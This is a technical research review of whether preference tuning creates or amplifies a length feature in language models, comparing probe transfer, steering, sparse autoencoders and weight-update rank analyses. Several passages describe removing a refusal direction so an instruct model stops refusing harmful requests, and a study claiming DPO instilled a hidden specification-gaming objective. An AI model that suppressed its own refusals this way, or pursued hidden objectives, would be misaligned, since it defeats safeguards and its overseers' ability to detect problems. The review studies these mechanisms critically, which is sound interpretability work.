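Most of the strongest candidate latents were in layers 1 to 3. One responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. Suppressing ten latents improved the reward models' accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points when the wrong answer was well formatted and the correct one was plain. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points when the correct answer was better formatted, as one would expect after removing a shortcut, and changed little when the formatting was the same. Suppressing latents found in one reward model also reduced the formatting bias in five others.

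Because the latents came from a dictionary learned on the base model, at least part of the preference for formatting relies on something pretraining produced. If a reward model favours headings and bullet points, a chat model trained against it may well write more of them, and its answers will probably grow longer even if neither model has a verbosity feature. But Sun and colleagues studied format in reward models, and did not study length or the chat models that write the answers. They also searched only the first ten layers, where the base model's dictionary still described the reward models well, so they could have missed other format features in later layers.

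They also tried subtracting the average difference in activations between formatted and plain answers. Azizi and colleagues also used an average difference to build their direction for concise reasoning. The subtraction reduced the reward models' overall accuracy from 66–71% to 48–60%, where 50% is chance. Although the two sets of answers had the same words, the average difference evidently contained much more than formatting. Long and short answers differ in far more ways, so a direction built from them probably contains even more that is unrelated to length.

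Completeness is another property that researchers could mistake for length. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning attempts and trained a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations on these attempts. They found latents that separated the two groups well. The high-reward attempts were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453, so researchers could easily have mistaken these latents for signs of either good reasoning or length.

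Nagilla and colleagues then tested how well simple properties of the text separated the groups. They measured the probability of ranking a random high-reward attempt above a random low-reward one, where 0.5 is chance. Length alone scored 0.60. Adding whether the attempt finished its reasoning section and whether it gave a boxed final answer raised the score to 0.70, although this figure varied widely between test splits. Of the high-reward attempts, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others. They conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the solution was complete.

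A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups. The first autoencoder separated them well only after Nagilla and colleagues had used the same data to select the latents that distinguished them. Anyone who looks for a verbosity latent by comparing long and short answers could make the same mistake. A fair comparison would use pairs of complete answers that contain the same information, with one longer than it needs to be.

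### Every change still needs a mechanism

The strongest argument against this view is that the way DPO counts tokens explains why training favors longer answers, but not how the model changes to produce them. Gradient descent might amplify an existing length direction, build a new one or change many separate behaviors.

A shift in the stopping rate also needs a mechanism. The model computes the end token's logit by multiplying the final activation vector, after rescaling, by a vector stored for that token. To lower the logit everywhere, tuning must change the stored vector or move the activations away from it. The base model already uses an end token, so either change would act on a mechanism that existed before tuning. The change could be simple, since scaling a fixed set of added vectors altered how readily the model stopped in the experiment with a frozen Qwen base model.

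This constant shift would not be a verbosity feature as defined here, because it does not depend on the input. But it would be a change along a direction, which a researcher could find and reverse. The third view is therefore stronger as a claim that tuning needs no verbosity feature than as a claim that no direction exists.

Tuning could also amplify existing features if verbosity is a bundle of habits. Something in the network must produce each habit, and tuning may only have strengthened the base model's existing tendencies to write caveats, lists and summaries. In that case, the amplification view is right about each habit and wrong only in assuming a single length direction. Han makes the related suggestion that later training may reweight the base model's existing tendency to continue.

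A single internal quantity could also control all of these habits. Han trained the wordy model further on pairs of answers that favoured brevity. Its average fell from 40 characters to 13 when the user asked it to stay within the request, and from 34 to 14 when the user asked for an informative answer without rambling. The text it added after a sufficient answer fell from 4 characters to 1. These drops are consistent with a shared control, but training that rewards short answers would also suppress many separate habits at once.

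Steering could distinguish these possibilities. One could find a direction for each habit in the tuned model, using pairs of answers that differ only in that habit, and remove the directions one at a time. If removing the direction for caveats also reduced lists, summaries and second examples, that would suggest a shared control worth looking for. If each removal affected only its own habit, and removing all of them returned answers to roughly their length before preference tuning, little of the added length would remain for a single verbosity feature to explain.

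## Do probes and steering directions carry over from the base model to the tuned model?

A probe fitted to the base model should still work in the tuned model if preference tuning reused the base model's length direction, and should fail if tuning replaced it. Unlike a crosscoder, the probe measures each model separately, so it can also detect a change in what activates the direction.

No published study appears to have trained a length probe on a base model and tested it on the tuned version. Researchers have run related tests for truthfulness, refusal and political leaning, and the results differed for each trait.

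### How the test works

To test whether a probe carries over, a researcher collects questions with answers, some from the base model and some from the tuned model. The researcher runs both models on the same token sequences and records their activations at one layer. The label for each token is the number of tokens left in the answer. The researcher fits a linear probe to the base model's activations, freezes it, and applies it to the tuned model's activations. The reverse test fits a probe to the tuned model and applies it to the base model.

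Suppose the frozen probe predicts 100 tokens plus 50 for each unit of activation along its direction, and four texts have activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the base model. The probe predicts 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens. If tuning adds 2 to every activation, the predictions become 250, 300, 350 and 400. If tuning doubles every activation, they become 200, 300, 400 and 500. Both times the predictions rise and the texts keep their order, as amplification predicts. Refitting the probe to the tuned model would hide the change.

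Scoring the probe by correlation would also hide the change, because the correlation is 1 before tuning and after either change. *LARFT* (2026), which studies how to train models to follow length instructions, treats a correlation near 1 as a sign that a layer strongly represents length. That is reasonable within one model, but not for this comparison.

In the steering half of the test, the researcher first confirms that adding the base direction makes the base model's answers longer. The researcher then adds that direction to the tuned model, and the tuned model's direction to the base model.

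| Base probe applied to the tuned model | Tuned model's response to the base direction | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same order, higher values | Similar to the base model's | Amplification |
| Higher values mainly on texts where the base activation was near zero | Similar to the base model's | Changed trigger |
| Same order, same values | Stronger than the base model's | Stronger read-out |
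| Same order | Little or none | Later layers have stopped using the direction |
| No useful prediction, and the reverse test also fails | Little or none | New or rotated feature |

In the fourth case, the probe transfers but the tuned model no longer responds to the base model's steering direction. This still counts against amplification, because something else must be making the tuned model's answers longer.

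### Why cosine similarity is not enough

Probes fit separately to the base and tuned models can make nearly the same predictions even when the cosine between their directions is low, so comparing them by cosine is quicker but can mislead. Suppose each probe is the sum of one unit along a shared length direction and two units along a direction of its own in which the activations hardly vary, with all three directions orthogonal. The two-unit components barely affect the predictions, so the probes agree on nearly every text, but their cosine is 0.2.

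Cosine similarity can also be high between directions that share no length component. If two vectors each contain two units of something shared, such as a formal style, and one unit of something separate, their cosine is 0.8. If length is in the separate part of one vector and absent from the other, the high cosine is not evidence of a shared length component.

Both problems occur in practice. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors meant to make models acknowledge cues in their prompts. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors built from different cues had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, compared with 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. Yet a vector built from one dataset steered the model on other datasets even though it did not align with the vectors built from them. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different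 datasets were moderately aligned but had no effect on behaviour.

Similarity between the base and tuned models also depends on the layer, so a comparison at only one layer could make the same two models look very similar or quite different. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, a rough early experiment posted on a forum, measured the cosine between the two models' vectors for traits such as sycophancy and agreeableness. The cosine was near 1 in the first layers, then fell, and for some traits rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11.

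### What to compare the results with

Using the same text for both models is the most important control. A tuned model that writes longer answers has more tokens left at a typical point in its own writing, even if tuning did not change how it represents any particular text.

Using identical text for both models also creates a problem, because a probe that detects something superficial about the prompt will transfer between almost any two models. For Llama on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues found that a predictor using only prompt-length features achieved more than a third of their probe's improvement over a constant guess. Prompt length is the same for both models, so this part of the prediction would transfer however much tuning changed the model. A regression on such features shows how much of the transfer is trivial.

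If a base-model probe fails on the tuned model, that failure should be compared with how the probe does on new kinds of text in the base model. In the same study, a probe trained on Llama's long reasoning problems had an error of 108 tokens on GSM8K, where a constant guess had an error of 70, even though the model was the same and only the kind of text had changed. A base probe fitted to encyclopedia articles and tested on chat answers might well fail even if tuning had changed nothing.

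Tuning may shift all of a model's activations somewhat, and some of that shift will fall along any direction one chooses. A rise along the length direction is therefore evidence of amplification only if it is large compared with the shifts along random directions and the directions of probes trained on shuffled labels. Each shift should be measured relative to how much activations normally vary along that direction.

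If a length direction has more effect after tuning, the tuned model may simply be easier to steer in general. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as putting a verb into the past tense. Steering with these vectors was more accurate in the instruction-tuned versions, by 21 percentage points for Llama, 9 for Gemma and 7 for Mistral. To test whether a general difference explains the length result, one would have to steer both the base and tuned models along unrelated directions.

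### Truthfulness transfers, and refusal mostly does not

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing version of this test in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, though they did not test length. They compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with Meta's Instruct version and with a model that other developers made from the same base using only supervised training. They repeated most of the work on Mistral 7B.

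To test this for truthfulness, researchers gave each model simple statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", after four labelled examples. They subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones and used the result as a probe. In the Instruct model, the base model's probe worked about as well as the Instruct model's own probe. It classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's probe, and the gap was under 4 percentage points on all six datasets.

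The base model's direction also worked for steering the Instruct model. Du and colleagues scored each intervention by how far it moved the model from answering "TRUE" towards "FALSE" or the reverse, where 1 is a complete flip. The base direction's score was always within 0.04 of the score for the Instruct model's own direction. Tuning seems to have left this direction unchanged, and later layers still respond to it in much the same way.

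Refusal gave a very different result. Each model's refusal direction was built from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The direction was then removed while the model responded to harmful requests, or added while it responded to harmless ones. The table shows how often the Instruct model refused.

| Direction used on the Instruct model | Refusals of harmful requests, direction removed | Refusals of harmless requests, direction added |
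|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| The supervised model's | 36% | 98% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model, and its cosine similarity with both tuned models' directions was very low. But adding it to the supervised model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. Removing it from the supervised model had no effect, though that test wasn't very informative, because removing the model's own direction only reduced refusals from 99% to 79%. Du and colleagues summarize the refusal direction as having limited forward transfer, which fits the Instruct model better than the supervised one.

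I suspect part of the failure comes from the difficulty of measuring refusal in a base model. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly represent harmfulness, with refusal as a small component. A base model also seldom behaves like a wordy assistant, so a verbosity direction taken from it could fail for the same reason. Including example answers of varied length in the prompt would help.

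Directions can also transfer from the tuned model to the base one. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) report that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. A direction taken from the chat model could induce or prevent refusals in the base model. They conclude that chat tuning reinforced an existing mechanism in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

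Du and colleagues found limited transfer from the base model to the chat model in the same two model families. The findings are compatible if the chat model's direction is mostly new but retains part of the old one. Steering the base model strongly enough along the chat model's direction would then cause refusals because of the old part. The old direction alone would do little in the chat model if later layers now respond mainly to the new part. Successful transfer from the chat model to the base model is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that tuning merely amplified what was there.

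Kissane and colleagues contrast these models with LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates the release of ChatGPT. Later base models were probably trained on many chatbot answers, including refusals and long-winded replies. A recent base model might therefore have a direction for chatbot verbosity that an older one lacked. Whether tuning creates or amplifies a verbosity feature would then depend on when the base model's developers collected the pretraining text.

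For factual knowledge, Du and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry. They copied one model's activations on a true statement into the other model as it processed a false one, and checked whether it then answered "TRUE". Copying from base to tuned almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that tuning kept the old representations usable and added new ones. If length behaved the same way, a probe trained on the base model could transfer well and still miss whatever tuning had added.

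### Political leaning survives with less variation

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) took a single political direction from a probe fitted to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations at layer 18 on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Tam then gave the Instruct model and its base model 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", and measured both models' activations along that direction.

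The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 (standard deviation 0.235), and the Instruct model's from −0.01 to 0.39 (standard deviation 0.07). The base model often continued a sentence in a partisan voice, while the Instruct model listed several perspectives. Tam acknowledges that the probe was fitted only to the Instruct model, so the base scores may not measure partisanship. Scoring the same tweets with the base model would have settled whether they do.

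Tam also steered both models along individual features from a sparse autoencoder. When steered towards anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model continued "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "a joke", while the Instruct model still gave a neutral description. Tam concludes that tuning left the political directions in place but cut their connection to the output, which would match the fourth row in the table of outcomes.

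That conclusion seems too strong. Tam notes that steering moved the partisan score equally in both models, but adding a fixed vector changes the score by a fixed amount whatever the model does with it. The pushes along single features were also fairly weak. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the score by 1.46, while the full probe direction moved it by 12. Tam describes earlier work in which pushing the Instruct model along the full direction changed its text and sometimes reversed its stance. The connection between the direction and the text may be weaker after tuning, but it still exists.

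One incidental result is more relevant to verbosity. On 83 of the 84 prompts, the feature that contributed most to the Instruct model's score had little to do with policy. The tweets that activated it most had numbered items, lettered sub-points and cited statistics. Tam attributes its activity to the formal, structured style that tuning encourages. It affected the partisan score because the tweets in that format came mostly from Republicans. A length probe could easily pick up formatting in the same way, and a researcher might then mistake a change in style for a change in how the model represents length.

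If length followed the political pattern, its range would narrow after tuning. In the earlier example, base activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 might become 4.0, 4.3, 4.6 and 4.9, so the predicted lengths would run from 300 to 345 tokens instead of from 150 to 300. The order would stay the same, but the shortest prediction would rise by 150 tokens and the longest by only 45. One would expect this from a model that gives even trivial questions a full answer.

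### Moving dictionaries and instructions between models

Transferring a whole sparse autoencoder tests many directions at once. *SAEs usually transfer*, another post by Kissane and colleagues, uses autoencoders trained on base models to reconstruct the chat models' activations. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the reconstructions preserved the chat model's predictions about as well as those from an autoencoder trained on the chat model. Most of what these chat models represent at the middle layer therefore lies along directions that their base models also use.

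The method failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differed by an unusually large amount. A follow-up post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, also found that success depends on the model and how developers tuned it. Even when reconstruction is good, we learn little about length, because length depends on changes too small to show up in the average prediction. The average could also miss the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found, because there are so few of them.

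Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, come closer to transferring a length direction between models. They build a vector for an instruction by subtracting a model's activation on a plain request from its activation on the same request with the instruction added. Some instructions concern length, such as "Answer using at most three sentences". They also find that instruction vectors from tuned versions of Gemma 2 can steer the base versions, sometimes better than the base model's own vectors.

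Like Gemma's length latents, though, these vectors represent explicit requests, and successful steering doesn't show that the base model ever produces anything similar by itself.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives a rough measure of how much of a steering vector's effect is lost when it is moved between related models. It trains vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. In three model families, vectors from the instruction-tuned model gave the base model 28% to 38% of the gain it got from its own vectors. The paper describes the directions as largely preserved, which overstates a transfer of about a third of the gain.

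Some of the loss may come from the chat template. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) learns a map between the activations of two tuned Gemma models of different sizes and uses it to transfer instruction vectors. The results were weak, and the paper suggests a mismatch as the reason: the vectors come from the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the chat template, while the map was learned from ordinary web text. A base probe could likewise fail on template tokens just because the format is unfamiliar to the base model. The test should also use a plain question-and-answer format that both models can handle.

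### Can a probe recognise a model trained to write long answers?

An anonymous 2026 paper, *Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, appears at first to show that DPO created a verbosity feature. The researchers trained versions of an already aligned Qwen-3 model on different preference data. For the length version, they made 2,866 artificial pairs in which the preferred answer was on average 3.39 times as long as the rejected one. A second version was trained on pairs that favoured flattery, and a comparison version on ordinary human preferences.

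They then gave all three models the same prompts and trained linear probes to identify which model had produced a set of activations. At layer 6, a probe distinguished the length version from the other two with 100% accuracy. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 66%, about the same as always guessing the larger class.

But the training had hardly changed answer length. On three benchmarks, the length version averaged 3,480 characters, about 1% more than the comparison version's 3,440. The researchers interpret this as a hidden objective that behavioural tests can't detect. A simpler explanation is that the training mostly failed to make the model verbose. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have hidden a difference, since an average of 3,440 characters is probably not far below that limit.

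A linear probe could tell the base and tuned models apart with perfect accuracy after almost any consistent change in the weights, even one that does not involve a verbosity feature. Both models received the same prompts, so every difference in their activations came from the weights. Suppose training shifts one component of the activation vector by 0.1 on every prompt, and that component normally varies by only 0.01 between prompts. The probe can then identify the model every time, even if the shift has no effect on the output.

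The length version also differed from the comparison model in its training setup. Both it and the flattery version used a learning rate four times as high, a smaller $\beta$, more training epochs and artificial data. By the last layer, the two versions' average shifts from the comparison model pointed in nearly the same direction, 17° apart. The paper interprets this as verbosity and flattery converging on a shared axis. But the flattery version's answers were slightly shorter than the comparison model's, so the overlap may simply reflect the shared training setup.

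The paper constructs a length vector by subtracting the comparison model's average activation at layer 6 from the length version's. The vector suppresses words such as "short" and "basically" when converted into vocabulary scores. This is suggestive, but the list also includes "shortcode", a programming term. The researchers removed the vector during generation and found no change in sycophancy scores. They did not report the effect on length, which would show whether the vector controls verbosity.

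A useful control would be to train the comparison model twice with different random seeds. If a probe could distinguish the two copies perfectly, its success on the length version would not be evidence about length. It would be better still to use the transfer test, training the probe to predict answer length within one model and then applying it to the other.

### Which trait should length resemble?

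Length probably behaves like truthfulness. If tracking length lowers a base model's pretraining loss, its length direction should be well developed before tuning, unlike its refusal direction, and should be easier to measure.

On the other hand, preference tuning often targets length directly, as it does refusal, and is much less likely to change how a model judges whether Seattle is in France. The directions for traits that tuning targets may change most, whatever directions the base model started with. The default length of an answer is also part of the model's own behaviour, like refusal, whereas in the truthfulness experiments the model judges a statement someone else wrote.

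Length may involve more than one trait. Estimating how much of a text remains is a judgement about the text, so a probe for it could transfer from the base model to the tuned model as easily as a probe for truthfulness. Deciding how much detail to offer is more like refusal, and the direction for it could change even if the first probe still works. To separate the two, researchers could use pairs of answers with the same content and fit one probe to the number of tokens left and another to whether the answer is padded.

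The first experiment could use existing models. Merzouk and colleagues fitted length probes to the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, and Du and colleagues transferred truthfulness probes from the base versions of these models to the Instruct versions. Combining the two methods would test whether a length probe fitted to the base model still works after tuning.

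## What weight differences and low-rank updates show, and what they do not

Tuning changes a model only by changing its weights, so subtracting the weights before tuning from the weights after it captures everything that training did. The result is billions of small differences that are hard to interpret. Researchers often summarise them by their rank, which is the number of independent directions the change uses. A low rank doesn't show that tuning only adjusted what pretraining had built, because strengthening an existing length direction and creating a new one can both be changes of rank one.

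### Weight differences, singular values and LoRA

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, each of which turns an input activation $x$ into an output $Wx$. The weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}$$

For the same input $x$, tuning changes the output by $\Delta W x$. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to describe weight changes and steering in one formula. A weight change adds a vector that depends on the input, while steering adds a fixed vector.

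The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece has an input vector $v_i$ and an output vector $u_i$, both of length 1, and a size $\sigma_i$, called a singular value. The piece takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and adds that multiple of $u_i$ to the output. The input vectors are at right angles to each other, and so are the output vectors. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a rank of at most 4,096.

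Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap tuning method that limits the rank in advance. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write it as

$$W_{\text{tuned}} = W_{\text{original}} + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

LoRA leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and trains only two smaller matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows. The update is their product scaled by $\alpha$, so its rank is at most $r$. With $r$ at 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. If developers use LoRA for preference tuning, the update has low rank because they chose a small $r$, so its low rank is not a finding about preference tuning.

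LoRA's success is more informative. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, mention recent studies in which LoRA performed competitively in reinforcement learning. A low-rank change can evidently be enough for some tasks, but full tuning may change the model in a different way, and even a low-rank change may create a new feature.

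### Different changes with the same rank

Consider a layer with two inputs, one for encyclopedia articles and one for casual questions. It can write to two output directions, the base model's length direction and a direction that the base model doesn't use. In the matrices below, the columns are the inputs (article, question) and the rows are the outputs (length, unused). The base model's matrix is

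$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This layer writes 2 units of length on an article and nothing on a question. Tuning might add any one of these:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{amplification}} \qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{changed trigger}} \qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{new feature}}$$

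Amplification raises the length activation on an article from 2 to 4. The changed trigger leaves the activation on an article at 2 and raises the activation on a question from 0 to 2. The new feature leaves the length direction unchanged and writes 2 units along the unused direction when the input is a question. All three updates have rank one and a singular value of 2, and they differ only in their input and output vectors.

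The new direction will lengthen answers only if later layers respond to it, which may require a change to another matrix. That change can also have rank one, with the new direction as its input vector and an output vector that makes the end token less likely. If tuning instead strengthens the read-out of the old length direction, the update has the same form, but with the old direction as its input vector.

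A high rank doesn't show that tuning created something new. If training multiplied every weight in a matrix $W$ by 1.1, the difference would be $0.1W$, which has the same rank as $W$ and adds no new direction. More realistically, suppose 1,000 MLP neurons in a layer each write a little along the length direction, and tuning makes them all about 10% more active by scaling up their keys. If the keys are linearly independent, the change to the key matrix has rank 1,000. If this happens in 20 layers, the ranks add up to 20,000, though the update's effect on length is to amplify one direction. DPO's effect on toxicity was spread over many neurons in roughly this way.

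### Comparing the update with the base model's length direction

A more useful test is to compare the vectors in the update with a length direction, $\ell$, found in the base model with probes and steering. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the test uses the output vectors of the update's largest components. If one of them is close to $\ell$, tuning changed how the layer writes to the existing length direction. For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, an input vector close to $\ell$ suggests that the layer now reads that direction more strongly.

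Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. Checking the ten largest output vectors of two matrices in each of 32 layers takes 640 comparisons, and the largest cosine will be about 0.05 by chance. A cosine of 0.3 would be well above that. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so it would be safer to compare the result with cosines for unrelated features of the base model, such as a direction for French.

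This can still miss a change that is spread thinly over many pieces. One can instead calculate how much of the whole update writes along $\ell$, taking $\ell$ to have length 1:

$$s = \frac{\lVert \ell^\top \Delta W \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2}$$

The denominator is the sum of the squares of all the entries in $\Delta W$. By chance, $s$ would be about 1/4,096, or 0.024%. In the two-by-two example, $s$ is 1 for both amplification and the changed trigger, and 0 for the new feature.

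Comparing $\ell^\top \Delta W$ with $\ell^\top W$ can separate amplification from a changed trigger. $\ell^\top W$ describes the inputs that already made the layer write to the length direction, and in the example it is (2, 0). $\ell^\top \Delta W$ is (2, 0) under amplification, a cosine of 1 with $\ell^\top W$, and (0, 2) under a changed trigger, a cosine of 0.

A low value of $s$ is harder to interpret. Most of what tuning changes probably has nothing to do with length, so the largest pieces may concern the chat format or refusals. To find the pieces that matter for length, researchers could remove one piece at a time from the tuned model and count the tokens in its answers.

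The length direction can also become more active without any change to the matrix that writes to it. Earlier layers change during tuning too, so the matrix receives a different input, $x'$, and the total change in its output is

$$W_{\text{tuned}}\,x' - W_{\text{original}}\,x = \Delta W x' + W_{\text{original}}(x' - x)$$

The last term can be large even when $\Delta W$ is zero, and the toxicity experiments found a change of this kind. We therefore need to interpret the weights together with the activations. Nobody appears to have made these comparisons for length.

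### New singular vectors under LoRA

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the SVD of each weight matrix before and after tuning. They looked for *intruder dimensions*, which are singular vectors in the tuned matrix that resemble none of the original ones. In Llama 2 7B, LoRA produced them among the singular vectors with the ten largest singular values, at ranks up to at least 256. Full tuning almost never did, whether the cosine similarity below which a vector counted as an intruder was set at 0.6, 0.9 or in between. The Llama models were tuned on mathematics, code or instruction following, so the results may not carry over to preference tuning.

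A new singular vector need not be a new feature, so the appearance of such vectors under LoRA does not show that LoRA creates features while full tuning reuses them. Shuttleworth and colleagues themselves point out that a vector can have a low cosine with every member of a complete set of perpendicular directions. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 such directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

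A base model's length direction could be a mixture of several singular vectors, since a feature need not line up with just one. If LoRA strengthened that direction until it became one of the matrix's top singular vectors, it would count as an intruder dimension, even though the base model had already used it for length. Shuttleworth and colleagues explain that adding a large enough rank-one term built from a random vector should create an intruder dimension. The same arithmetic applies when the vector is a length direction the base model already had.

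Full tuning could also create a feature without producing an intruder among the top ten singular vectors. If the tenth-largest singular value in a matrix is 20, a new component with a singular value of 2 won't rank in the top ten. It might still affect length considerably, because lowering the end token's logit by only 0.7 roughly halves the chance of stopping.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested how the intruders affect the model. In a Llama model tuned on mathematics with rank 256, they scaled the largest intruder in each matrix down to 30% of its size. This reduced test accuracy by only 0.1% and reversed a third of the damage that tuning had done to the model's predictions of pretraining text. At rank 16, the same change reduced accuracy by 15%. A large new singular vector can therefore have a large effect on the trained task or almost none. Repeating the test on a model preference-tuned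 with LoRA and measuring answer length would show whether its intruders affect verbosity.

### Sparse updates of nearly full rank

Full preference tuning doesn't seem to produce low-rank updates. Mukherjee and colleagues compared publicly released models before and after this stage. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers. Although most weights didn't change, the average rank of the 8-billion model's update matrices was 99.8% of the maximum. Supervised tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged in the models they examined.

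An update can be sparse and still have full rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.98% zeros, but its rows are linearly independent, so its rank is 4,096.

The 99.8% figure rules out the literal claim that full DPO makes a low-rank update, but a few directions could still dominate the update, because rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small. If one singular value is 10 and the other 4,095 are 0.001, the rank is 4,096, but the largest value accounts for more than 99.99% of the sum of squares. We would need the singular values themselves to know how concentrated the update is.

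Numerical precision may also affect both results. The models use bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Smaller changes to a weight can be lost in rounding, which makes the update look sparser. Rounding also adds small irregular errors to the remaining changes, and these could make a low-rank update nearly full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues allow for precision by treating differences of up to 0.00001 as zero, but that doesn't restore changes lost to rounding.

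They have other evidence that the sparse pattern is meaningful. When they repeated DPO and trained only the weights that had changed the first time, every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value under full tuning, and average test scores were slightly higher (41.9 against 40.3). The sets of weights changed in two runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. They suggest that structure in the pretrained model partly determines which weights will change.

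A sparse update does not by itself show that tuning reuses the pretrained model's features. Changing 18.6% of the weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means changing about 3.1 million numbers. A rank-one update that writes to a new direction needs only 8,192 numbers to specify its input and output vectors, so a sparse update has ample room for one. Pretraining could influence which weights change while tuning still uses them to build a new feature.

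### DPO as a shift along one direction

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO acts like a single steering vector. They tuned Llama 2 7B on two preference datasets and, for each held-out prompt, subtracted the original model's final-layer activation from the tuned model's. The shifts were almost parallel, and most had a cosine between 0.92 and 0.96 with the average shift. When they put the shifts side by side in a matrix, its second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first.

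This is compatible with a full-rank weight update, because Raina and colleagues decomposed changes in activations, not weights. Even a random weight change could give a similar result. Suppose the activations entering a matrix share a common part that is 2.8 times as long as the part that varies between prompts. A random full-rank change to the matrix scales both parts by about the same factor and maps them to unrelated directions. Each prompt's shift then has a cosine of about 0.94 with the average shift, because the larger part is the same for every prompt. A comparison with random weight changes of the same size is needed before treating parallel shifts as a property of DPO.

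Raina and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. For two possible next tokens $a$ and $b$ after the same text, the gap in log-probability is

$$\log \pi(a \mid x) - \log \pi(b \mid x) = h(x) \cdot (e_a - e_b)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the final activation, and $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the vectors the model stores for tokens $a$ and $b$. Favouring $a$ over $b$ means pushing $h(x)$ along $e_a - e_b$. The paper treats this direction as shared across all prompts.

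Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, repeat the derivation but warn that the direction changes whenever the two tokens change, so the formula alone doesn't imply a common direction. They add that for answers longer than one token, the formula is exact only at the point where the two answers first differ.

The warning is particularly important for length because two answers to the same question often differ from the first word. If one begins with "Paris" and the other with "The", the formula gives a direction that favours one opening word over the other, whichever answer is longer. The formula would apply directly to length if the longer answer repeated the shorter one exactly and then continued with "Additionally" where the shorter one stopped. DPO would then push along $e_{\text{Additionally}} - e_{\text{end}}$, and a similar pair might give $e_{\text{However}} - e_{\text{end}}$.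 If the three token vectors are equally long and at right angles, these two directions have a cosine of 0.5, since both push away from the end token. Such pairs would produce a shared direction for length, built partly from a vector the base model already had, but they are probably rare in real preference data.

In another experiment, Raina and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the tuned model's activations, and its scores for alignment and toxicity returned almost to their values before tuning. This is not very surprising, because if the shifts are equally long and have cosines of 0.94 with their average, the subtraction removes about 88% of the squared distance between the two models' final activations. Whether the answers also became shorter matters more here, but they measured safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and similarity to reference answers, not length. They also set $\beta$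 to 1, well above the 0.1 in earlier examples, so DPO may have lengthened the model's answers less than usual.

Most importantly, they did not compare the average shift with directions the original model already used. Parallel shifts could come from a length direction the model already had or from one that tuning created.

### When a small update has many effects

A low-rank weight update doesn't guarantee a shift along a single direction in the activations. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train low-rank adapters on the attention matrices, which control how each token collects information from earlier ones. A small change to what a token attends to can have very different effects depending on what the earlier tokens contain, so the shift varies with the text even though the adapter's weights are fixed after training.

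They then measured how well a conventional steering direction matched the adapter's average effect for each of 150 concepts. The match was better for concepts that change the whole text, such as its language or output format, than for concepts such as how an argument is framed or a discussion develops. If verbosity behaves similarly, one direction might capture a preference for headings and lists fairly well but miss much of the tendency to develop points at unnecessary length.

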